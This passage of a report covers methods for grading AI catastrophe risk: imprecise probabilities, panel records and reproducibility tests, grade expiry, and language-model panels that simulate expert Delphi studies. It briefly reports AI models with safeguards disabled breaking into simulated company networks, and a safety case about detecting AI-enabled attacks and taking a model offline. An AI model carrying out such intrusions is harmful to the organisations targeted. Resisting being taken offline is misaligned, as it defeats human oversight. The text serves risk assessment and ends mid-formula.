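The nested ranges are a form of imprecise probability, which represents someone's beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of one. The simplest form is a single interval. Wilson and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who thinks the chance that an AI model will produce inaccurate information is between 25% and 50%. The evaluator considers inaccurate information at least as probable as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as probable as one head in one toss. The evaluator does not favour any value within the interval.

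Risk scientists also rate the knowledge behind a probability as strong, moderate or weak. Wilson and colleagues recommend adding these strength-of-knowledge ratings to any estimate of uncertainty. Under Flage and Aven's criteria, knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree and the processes involved are well understood. It is weak if it seriously fails any of these criteria. The criteria overlap with the IPCC's, but they explicitly cover assumptions, which often matter most in an AI risk model. For example, the panel may have good data on attacks but have to assume that hospitals will not improve their defences.

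A weak rating is not a criticism of the assessors. Wilson and colleagues note that a careful assessment with little data may be of higher quality than a careless one with plenty. They also cite research in which people found probabilities more informative when accompanied by strength-of-knowledge ratings.

"P(doom)" is a popular name for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI.

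His example is a die with six sides, of which you have seen three. One has a star and two are blank. You know that at least one side in six has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling one is 1/6, or 17%. At most four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6, or 67%. If you assume the hidden sides resemble those you have seen, the probability is 1/3. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Lohn writes an expert's view as [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, I is ignorance, and the three add up to 1. Then

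Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C/(C + N).

This can help show what people disagree about. In one survey, a group concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%, while a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief. The concerned group might hold [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. They would then agree on the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, but the sceptics would see much more evidence against one. But nobody asked the groups for these figures, and Lohn thinks their written reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

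Combining several experts' figures is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent and on how the rule treats conflict:

| What the rest represents | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
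| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the first row, the combined evidence supports a catastrophe unless both experts are ignorant, so Belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. In the other two rows, the experts agree on a catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief of 0.03/0.71 = 0.042, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

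Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is closely related to the geometric mean of odds.

Another weakness of the formula for probability is that it ignores I. Someone with a tiny amount of evidence for a catastrophe, none against it and almost total ignorance, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999], would have a probability of 100%. A panel should not calculate probabilities this way. Lohn recommends asking experts for the probability directly, then asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two questions about evidence are useful even if the experts answer in words. Lohn accepts that the rules for combining answers can produce strange results, and that analysts have had far more practice estimating probabilities than Belief and Plausibility.

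### The case for a plain probability

Some philosophers would use ordinary probabilities even when knowledge is poor. *Climate Change Assessments* quotes John Broome's advice on climate policy to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". A government deciding whether to pay for backup systems will act as if the attack had some probability, even if no one states it. If the experts give only a range, officials have to choose a point within it.

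Plain probabilities also let others check the forecasters later. A common measure, for which lower scores are better, is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose two forecasters each assess 100 events, of which 70 happen. The first gives every event 70% and scores 0.21. The second gives every event 95% and scores 0.27. If both had written "likely" in the IPCC's sense, their forecasts would have looked identical, and nobody could have told that the second was overconfident. Ranges have a similar problem, because a forecaster who always answers "0–100%" is never wrong.

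Catastrophes are too rare for forecasts of them to be scored, but forecasts of smaller, related events can be. Each expert should therefore record a single probability for every question, even if the summary also gives a range.

A panel can make its confidence checkable too, by predicting how far its estimate will move. It might give an 80% chance that its median will still be between 2% and 10% after another year of research. It should not expect the estimate to rise or fall on average, because it could then make that change now. If the estimate is 4.5% and the panel sees a 50% chance that new evidence will lower it to 2%, and otherwise expects it to rise, it should expect a rise to 7% (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5).

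### A form of words

The hospital panel's summary could read:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Outcome | By 31 December 2028, a single AI-assisted attack shuts down the clinical computers of at least 100 EU hospitals for 72 hours or longer. |
| Severity | If this happens, most of the experts expect 10–200 deaths from delayed care. |
| Likelihood | The panel's median probability is 4.5%, or about 1 in 22. |
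| Confidence | The panel has medium confidence that the probability is 2–10% and high confidence that it is 0.5–25%. The evidence is medium: laboratory tests are consistent, but nobody has tested an attack on many real hospitals. |
| Disagreement | Agreement is medium. The ten experts' answers were 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 20%. They differ mainly on how many hospitals share the same software flaws. |

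The confidence row mentions probabilities, although US intelligence analysts have to keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. Mixing them is hard to avoid here, because confidence in a range means nothing without the range. In a short version, the panel can give the median in one sentence and write "Our confidence in this estimate is medium" in the next, followed by the reason.

If the panel grades a probability of 1% to under 5% as moderate and 5% to under 20% as high, its median falls in the moderate grade. The 2–10% range extends into "high", and the 0.5–25% range runs from below moderate to above high. The panel should state this overlap beside the grade. If the evidence were limited and agreement low, the panel could leave out the confidence level, as Mastrandrea and colleagues advise, and still publish the ten answers with the reasons for them.

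## Recording the procedure and testing whether it repeats

The hospital panel's summary takes a minute to read, but it doesn't include enough information to check the grade. An outsider who wants to recompute the "moderate" grade, or put the same questions to other experts, needs a full record of the procedure. Organisers should keep this record as they work, because experts' reasons are hard to recover years later, as the IPCC found with its burning embers diagrams.

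### What the record should contain

| Item | What to record | What organisers may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Dated versions, with the rules for grading, aggregation and split grades | Nothing |
| Experts | Eligibility rule, source of names, numbers who declined or left, declared interests | Names |
| Evidence table | The version experts saw in each round, with quality ratings and cutoff date | Details that would help an attacker or that belong to a developer |
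| Questions | Exact wording, order, definitions and background figures | Dangerous details |
| Answers | Every answer from every round, under a code that stays the same for each expert | The link between codes and names |
| Reasons | Written reasons and notes of the discussion | Passages that identify someone or describe an attack |
| Calculation | Code, software version, any weights and random seed | Nothing |
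| Dissent | Minority grades and objections, in the dissenters' own words | Names |
| Departures | What the organisers changed, when, why, and whether they had seen any answers | Nothing |
| Expiry | Date, triggers for review and the person responsible | Nothing |

In *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues used a Delphi study to develop a reporting standard for Delphi studies.

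The exact wording of the questions is especially important. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. One question asked what percentage of panel members would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress best matched each of three scenarios, "slow", "moderate" and "rapid". The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the researchers reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A critic who had read the published wording objected, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, that 23% was a predicted share of votes. Someone who is 51% sure that 23% of members will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. The institute then corrected its report.

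Organisers also need to keep the evidence as the experts saw it. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel what share of working hours generative AI assists, and showed them a starting figure of 2%. A later version of the source gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Without a record of the 2% figure, readers couldn't tell that the experts had started from a lower number. Murphy and colleagues also dropped a question about AI in schools because many people had misread it, and disclosed this in a footnote. A panel should record every such change to its procedure, or readers may suspect that it dropped questions with inconvenient answers.

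Dissent can reveal problems with the scale itself. A member of the MIT-led panel, quoted in the trade publication PPC Land, called the severity question "severely flawed". The member argued that if 200 graphic designers who each earn $50,000 lose a year's work to AI, the damage already exceeds $1 million, even if society benefits overall. The loss would be $10 million, which the study's scale counts as "substantial". At least one expert therefore took the scale to ignore benefits.

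### Withholding sensitive details

On a small panel, a member's job and country can be enough to identify them. Organisers can describe the members as a group and publish the answers separately, under codes instead of names. The MIT-led study names many of its experts as co-authors or in its acknowledgements but does not link them to their answers.

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as the steps a model took to break into a network, and some belongs to a developer. The public evidence table can still have a row for each withheld finding, giving its type, date, quality rating and owner. The panel can also answer each question twice, before and after seeing the withheld evidence. If the median rises from 4% to 9% and this moves the grade to "high", readers know the grade depends on evidence they cannot see.

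A reviewer with permission to see everything and no stake in the result can then check the full record. The reviewer should recompute the grade from the original files, compare them with the public copy and confirm that each deletion has a valid reason. When the panel finishes, the organisers can publish a cryptographic hash of the files, which is a short string calculated from their contents. Even a small change to the files produces a different string, so a matching hash later shows that nobody has altered them.

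Readers still have to trust the reviewer. A developer should therefore not choose the reviewer for an assessment of its own models, and the reviewer should be free to publish any objections.

### Recomputing the grade and asking again

Recomputation is the easiest test. An outsider runs the published code on the anonymised answers and checks that it gives exactly the published grade, then tries other aggregation rules to see whether the grade changes. Some results can't be recomputed from the answers and code alone. For example, Murphy and colleagues weight their respondents to resemble the people they originally set out to survey, so outsiders also need the weights.

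The answers may also contradict each other. A panel is inconsistent if it gives an attack on at least 100 hospitals a higher probability than an attack on at least ten. In 1996, a Spanish panel on heart procedures met again to discuss 90 possible inconsistencies among about 2,000 ratings. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) reports that most were borderline cases in which one or two members could have changed the result.

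To test whether experts repeat their own answers, the organisers give them the same questions and evidence again, with a blank form. After a week, the experts may remember what they wrote, but after six months they will have read about new models and can't fully ignore what they have learned, even if the organisers ask them to judge only the original evidence. A gap of one or two months is a reasonable compromise, and the experts should list any news that affected their answers.

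Delphi researchers more often measure stability, which is how little the answers change from one round to the next. Experts can give stable answers and still disagree with each other, as the IPCC's land panel found with food supply. Stability between rounds is also weak evidence that experts would give the same answers later, because they still have their recent answers to go by. In the MIT-led study, those answers were already filled in when experts began the next round.

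Organisers can use resampling to estimate how a similar panel might answer. A computer draws ten answers at random from the hospital panel's ten, allowing repeats, takes the median, and does this thousands of times. About 56% of these draws would give the attack a grade of "moderate" and 44% "high", because the real median of 4.5% is close to the 5% boundary. Researchers have used resampling on a small Delphi panel of similarly trained experts and found its results stable. But resampling cannot add the views of people the organisers never invited, so it probably makes a grade look more reproducible than it is.

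### Parallel panels and kappa

Medical researchers have run the harder test, in which separate panels answer the same questions. They used the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, developed in the 1980s to judge when a medical procedure does more good than harm. Experts receive a literature review and a long list of patient descriptions. For each description, they rate the procedure from 1 (harms greatly outweigh benefits) to 9 (benefits greatly outweigh harms), first alone and then again after a meeting. A median of 1–3 means "inappropriate", 4–6 "uncertain" and 7–9 "appropriate". If the members disagree too much, the rating is "uncertain" whatever the median. The method turns private ratings into a grade much as an AI risk panel would.

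In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) set up three nine-member panels for restoring blood flow to the heart and three for hysterectomy. They drew the members at random from medical societies' lists of nominees, balancing the specialties. For 94–96% of patient descriptions, any two heart panels agreed on whether the procedure was inappropriate. For the hysterectomy panels, the figure was 70–88%.

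High agreement can be misleading when one answer is rare. Suppose two panels each decide whether 100 AI risks are "high":

| | "High" is rare | "High" is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both panels say "high" | 3 | 47 |
| Only panel A says "high" | 3 | 3 |
| Only panel B says "high" | 3 | 3 |
| Neither says "high" | 91 | 47 |
| **Observed agreement** | **94%** | **94%** |
| **Agreement expected by chance** | **89%** | **50%** |
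| **Kappa** | **0.47** | **0.88** |

In the first column, each panel calls six risks "high". If they chose these at random, they would both say "high" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4% of risks and both say "not high" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4%, a total of about 89%. Kappa corrects for this, as in the GRADE studies, and runs from 0 for agreement no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.94 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887) = 0.47.

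The panels agree on 94 risks, but they agree on only three of the nine that at least one panel rates "high". Readers of an AI risk summary care most about those nine.

Shekelle and colleagues found the same pattern. Kappa for judging procedures inappropriate was 0.52 for the heart panels and 0.51 for the hysterectomy panels, even though their raw agreement differed widely. Kappa for judging heart procedures necessary was 0.83. When the researchers applied each panel's ratings to real patients, the share of procedures judged inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, while the share judged necessary varied by 20%.

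The two kappas of about 0.5 give little support to Fitch and colleagues' suggestion that panels are most reliable when they have solid evidence, because the heart and hysterectomy panels did almost equally well on inappropriate procedures once chance was taken into account. If they are right, panels on frontier AI would be less reliable, because the evidence there is weaker. There is stronger evidence that a panel's membership affects its ratings. Fitch and colleagues report that doctors who perform a procedure rate it most favourably and primary care doctors rate it least favourably. A panel with many employees of AI developers might show a similar bias.

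The way members communicate may matter too. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999), three panels rated 2,894 patient descriptions. The kappa for these ratings, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.53. The researchers then applied the ratings to 1,020 real cases. A panel of eye surgeons and other eye specialists judged 92% of the operations appropriate, as did a mixed panel that met in person. A mixed panel that worked by post judged only 70% appropriate. The postal panel also had different members, so we cannot tell from this study how much the lack of a meeting mattered.

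An AI risk panel could copy the design of Shekelle and colleagues by listing 30 qualified people, sorting them by field and assigning them at random to two panels with separate facilitators. The panels should grade several dozen narrow questions, because they could easily agree on a single grade by chance. A second team of organisers could also build its own evidence table from the same protocol, which would be more demanding but could reveal errors in the table.

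### Two AI panels with very different answers

No one has yet run such a test on catastrophic AI risk, but two large panels have answered questions that sound alike. In the MIT-led study, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts on the institute's panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Each of those 18 estimates is therefore more than 30 times the institute's figure.

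| | MIT-led panel | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | September–November 2025 | May–June 2026 |
| Catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or more in losses, or comparable harm to, for example, democracy | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, about 800 million people |
| Cause | Each of 24 AI risks separately | AI as a whole |
| Assumption | No new measures against AI risks | None |
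| Answer | 100 points spread over five severity levels | Probability of one event |
| Published figure | Mean | Median |

The definitions probably explain most of the gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the same experts also considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, which is roughly 50 times the 0.3% for the much larger catastrophe and well within the MIT-led panel's range. The 16% is approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the experts' own products.

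The panels may still disagree. An event that kills 50 people is much more likely than one that kills a million, so if the institute's experts had used the MIT-led definition, their answer might have been well below 16%. The MIT-led panel gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. But its definition includes political harm and may include losses that build up over several years. The institute's median expert expects the FBI to receive reports of $25 billion in cybercrime losses in 2026 if AI progresses slowly. Five years at that rate would total $125 billion, although AI would not be responsible for all of it.

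The form of the question could also have a large effect. An expert who has no idea how severe a harm will be might spread 100 points evenly over the five levels, which puts 20% on "catastrophic". *A major flaw* cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they filled in "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. The respondents were members of the public. Experts with settled views are probably less affected by the format, but nobody has measured how much less. The MIT-led study also uses means, so a few very high answers would raise its figures.

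Different assumptions explain less of the gap between the two estimates. The institute's median rises only to 1% if AI progress is rapid, and falls to 0.08% if it is slow. The MIT-led panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities falls from 21.5% to 12% with new safety measures, which is still 40 times the institute's figure.

The effect of the choice of experts is harder to judge. On the MIT-led panel, AI risk specialists rated their own subjects. The institute recruited prominent computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry staff, but only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on its lists had taken part by late 2025. Among those who responded to its first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues found that correcting for this did not meaningfully change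 the early results, which did not include the catastrophe question. They also found only small differences between professions. This suggests that the question affects the answers more than the sample does, though none of the institute's groups matches the MIT-led panel.

To test whether the definitions and format or the choice of experts explains the gap, researchers could give a random half of each panel the other panel's question. The definitions and format would explain the gap if answers differed by question within each panel, and the choice of experts would explain it if the two panels still differed when answering the same question.

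### When a grade expires

Some expert grades last for years. In 1984, a RAND/UCLA panel rated surgery to clear the neck arteries when only one randomised trial had tested it. Six more trials appeared over the next 14 years. Fitch and colleagues report that these trials confirmed the ratings for 44 kinds of patient, who made up about 30% of those having the operation, and contradicted none. But they warn that ratings can become obsolete, since new techniques can make an operation safe for patients who were once too frail.

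Evidence on frontier AI can become obsolete within months. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. A model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and that summer no model had yet completed the hardest one. In December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both of these OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. If a panel had issued a cyber risk grade that summer and made it valid for a year, an important piece of its evidence would have been out of date by December.

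The result doesn't show that the models could shut down a real hospital. The researchers had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The panel should therefore review its grade but not raise it automatically.

Each grade needs an expiry date, perhaps six months away for cyberattacks and a year for risks that change more slowly. After that date, the organisers should mark it "expired" until the panel has reviewed it. They also need triggers for an earlier review. For the hospital grade, these could be:

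- a model completes a test that no model had completed when the panel met;
- an AI-assisted attack shuts down several hospitals at once;
- a developer releases a freely downloadable model as capable as the best one in the evidence table;
- most hospitals adopt a defence against the main type of attack;
- someone finds an error in a question or an important source.

The list of triggers should include evidence that could lower a grade as well as evidence that could raise it, or reviews will tend to push grades upwards. A named person should watch for the triggers and decide within a fixed time, such as 30 days, whether to reconvene the panel.

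Experts can also say in advance how a trigger would change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute does something similar on a dashboard that uses AI models as forecasters. In September 2026, the models' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 under the assumption that AI would progress faster than each model had forecast. A panel could publish such conditional estimates for use until it meets again.

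When the panel regrades a risk, it should keep the old questions and definitions where possible, and record any changes in evidence, method and membership separately. It should also account for the shorter time left before a fixed deadline. The hospital panel gave a 4.5% chance of an attack by 31 December 2028. Suppose it made that estimate at the end of 2026 and the danger stays constant. After a year without an attack, the chance of one in the remaining year is 1 − √0.955, or about 2.3%. The estimate has roughly halved although hospitals are no safer, so the panel should also publish a new estimate for the next two years.

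## Using language models as the expert panel

A human panel is slow to convene and expensive to reconvene when its grade expires. SaferAI's experts took eight weeks to estimate one ransomware scenario, at a cost of about $10,000. In *Scalable Delphi*, which first appeared in February 2026, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz put the same questions to five experts simulated by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. The simulated panel took 11 minutes and cost $11.

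Organisers can also save every instruction and document a model receives, and a model can start each conversation with no memory of the last. Organisers can therefore change one thing and ask again, which is hard with people. For instance, the organisers of the hospital panel could remove the finding that many hospitals share the same software flaws and see how far a simulated panel's estimate falls.

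### How Scalable Delphi works

The procedure copies a human Delphi study, with a language model in every role:

1. The organisers write the question and assemble the evidence, as they would for people.
2. They describe five personas. For cyberattacks these were a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
3. The model answers once as each persona, without seeing the other answers, and gives an estimate with reasons.
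4. Another copy of the model acts as mediator. It summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, but names nobody and recommends no number.
5. Each persona reads the summary, then revises or confirms its estimate.
6. The organisers take the arithmetic mean of the final estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested this on questions with known answers. They took the published results of three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one success rate at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other results and a description of each AI system. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave estimates that correlated with the true rates at 0.87–0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When the researchers removed the names and descriptions, the correlation on one benchmark, Cybench, fell to around zero or below, so the panels were using the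 evidence. The models do not seem to have memorised the scores, because when asked to recall the Cybench results without context, they were wrong by 13–19 percentage points on average, compared with about 5 in the test.

Still, this is a fairly easy task. One simulated expert estimated that GPT-4o would score about 30% because the model seemed weaker than a system that scored 38% and stronger than one that scored 22.5%. Someone estimating how many criminals will use AI in 2028 has no similar known values for comparison.

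### Comparisons with human panels

In SaferAI's pilot on malware, the estimates of the two human discussion groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5.0 points of the group with the higher estimates, which is less than the gap between the two human groups, but it must then have been at least 11.6 points (16.6 − 5.0) from the other group. The Opus 4.1 panel was 12.8 points from the group with the higher estimates.

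On ransomware, the model panels stayed close to SaferAI's nine human experts when estimating probabilities, but not always when estimating amounts. These are the median final answers for the most capable AI considered:

| | Baseline | Humans | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 8,400 attempts for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. If the panels agreed on everything else, their annual loss estimates would differ by a factor of about 19. If each grade spans a factor of ten, as in the hospital example, the panels would normally publish different grades. Their written reasons don't explain the gap, since both panels named the same limits on the number of attacks, such as law enforcement.

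Another difference came from ambiguous wording. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The human experts took $550,000 as their starting point. Four of the five personas in each model panel started from about $165,000 (30% of $550,000), the average across all victims, including those who pay nothing. The remaining Opus 4.1 persona interpreted the question as the humans had, but cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the mediator's summary showed it to be an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000.

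Opus 4.1's $165,000 calculation appeared in its step-by-step reasoning but not in the reasons it submitted to the panel. Organisers should therefore save both, where the developer makes the reasoning available.

The researchers also repeated a 2019 study by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, in which 22 experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both model panels had medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, the model panels did best near a known baseline and diverged as they extrapolated further, and assessing catastrophic risk mostly requires extrapolation.

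### Five personas are not five experts

The choice of model matters more than the choice of personas. In the ransomware exercise's first round, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same persona on the two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models barely changed, at 4.4. In the malware exercise, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" moved the panel's estimates by only 2–3 points.

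A simple formula shows why adding personas helps so little. If n experts make errors of similar size, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging their answers reduces the error only as much as averaging

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts would. With a correlation of 0.8, five personas are worth 1.19 independent experts and fifty are worth 1.24. No number of personas can be worth more than 1.25.

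In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one model play all five members of a panel on Germany's energy transition. They told the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, and kept the transcript, which runs to more than 250,000 words. An outsider can use it to trace each decision, but all the arguments come from one model.

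Using many different models does not fully solve the problem. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably partly repeating what people had published. Kauk warns that the models may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

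Lorenz and Fritz accept that the spread of a panel's final answers understates its uncertainty. They recommend looking at the first-round spread and at the disagreement between different models.

### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its top claim rests on smaller claims, and a reader may want to know how probable each one is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a Delphi panel of language models to estimate some of these probabilities.

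The panel consisted of 50 copies of the small model GPT-4o-mini in 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst. It answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers varied less between rounds. This rule is questionable because it penalises a copy for changing its answer in response to a good argument.

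The researchers tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, posted after the model's training data ended, and found it better calibrated than the site's own forecasts. But calibration alone is a weak test. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who gave every event a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the more likely events from the less likely ones.

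They then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in a published safety case on cyberattacks. For example, the panel gave a 67% chance that developers' incentives against shutting down a system would undermine the argument. Over ten reruns, each estimate had a standard deviation of between 4 and 7 percentage points.

To get from the parts to the top claim, Barrett and colleagues applied two rules from an existing method called Assurance 2.0. If all n parts must hold and they are independent, the probability of the claim C is their product:

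P(C) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ.

The more cautious rule adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 1:

P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P₁) + (1 − P₂) + … + (1 − Pₙ)].

The researchers list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the second holds however the parts are related.

Their example is a claim that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. They assumed a 60% chance that monitoring detects the attack within a day, a 90% chance that the developer then revises its safety case within five days, and an 80% chance that it then takes the model offline within a day. Multiplying these gives 43%, and the cautious rule gives at least 30%. Four more assumptions connect the evidence to these claims and the claims to the conclusion. When the researchers included them, the product fell to about 20% and the cautious rule gave no assurance.

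For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each of the seven parts would need a probability of about 99.3% under either rule (0.95^(1/7), or 1 − 0.05/7). That allows only 0.7 percentage points of doubt in each part, but the panel's answers varied by several points between reruns. They might vary less near 100%, but a panel this unstable is a poor way to establish that a probability is 99.3% and not 97%. The researchers doubt that developers can reach such high confidence, and think the main benefit of the exercise is a better safety case.

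### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, launched in September 2026, is a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes every week. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

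Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of key sources. The institute publishes each model's forecasts and their unweighted median. The shortest questions cover six months and the longest run to 2100. A catastrophe again means the death of at least 10% of humanity, but the models also forecast smaller harms, such as incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees an advantage in forecasting smaller harms, because people can observe them and may learn from them about larger ones.

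The institute compared the models' forecasts of 10 September with the median answers its human experts had given to similar questions in May and June:

| Catastrophe | Models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

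The models' longer-term figures are two to three times as high as the experts'. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two estimates must both be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5 was therefore the outlier, and Anthropic's two models differed by a factor of at least three. The models may have found the experts' forecasts or other published estimates in their searches, so any similarity between the models' figures and the experts' is not independent confirmation.

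### Does accuracy on short-term questions carry over?

The Forecasting Research Institute argues for taking these forecasts seriously partly because of results from ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasting. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models. AIRO's models work differently, so they may not be equally accurate.

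Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last questioned superforecasters in 2024 and has since compared newer AI systems with that fixed baseline. Good Judgment has a stake in this objection because it sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that entrants receive the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found that none had reliably beaten that price. A system can score well on these questions by mostly copying a good price, but no well-tested price exists for the end of civilisation.

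By November 2026, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Their performance is less clear on other kinds of question, including the conditional forecasts ("if this law passes, how likely is that outcome?") that risk assessors need to compare safeguards. The models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

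Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it solved one. One miss is weak evidence, but repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying. If the models on AIRO share this tendency, their estimates of AI risk may be too low, and taking the median won't correct this. Telling a model to assume rapid progress doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that the model then raises all its AI-related estimates without really working out the implications.

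The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that human forecasters answered in 2022 and that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but their estimates of existential risk from AI differed by roughly a factor of ten, as Kauk notes. We therefore cannot use these short-term scores to decide which group to believe about catastrophe.

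### What happens when someone runs it again?

A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different numbers. Kauk asked each model the same question five times. The reliability of a single answer was 0.54, meaning that only about half of the variation in answers reflected lasting differences between models and settings. The rest was variation between runs. The average of n runs has a reliability of

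nr/(1 + (n − 1)r),

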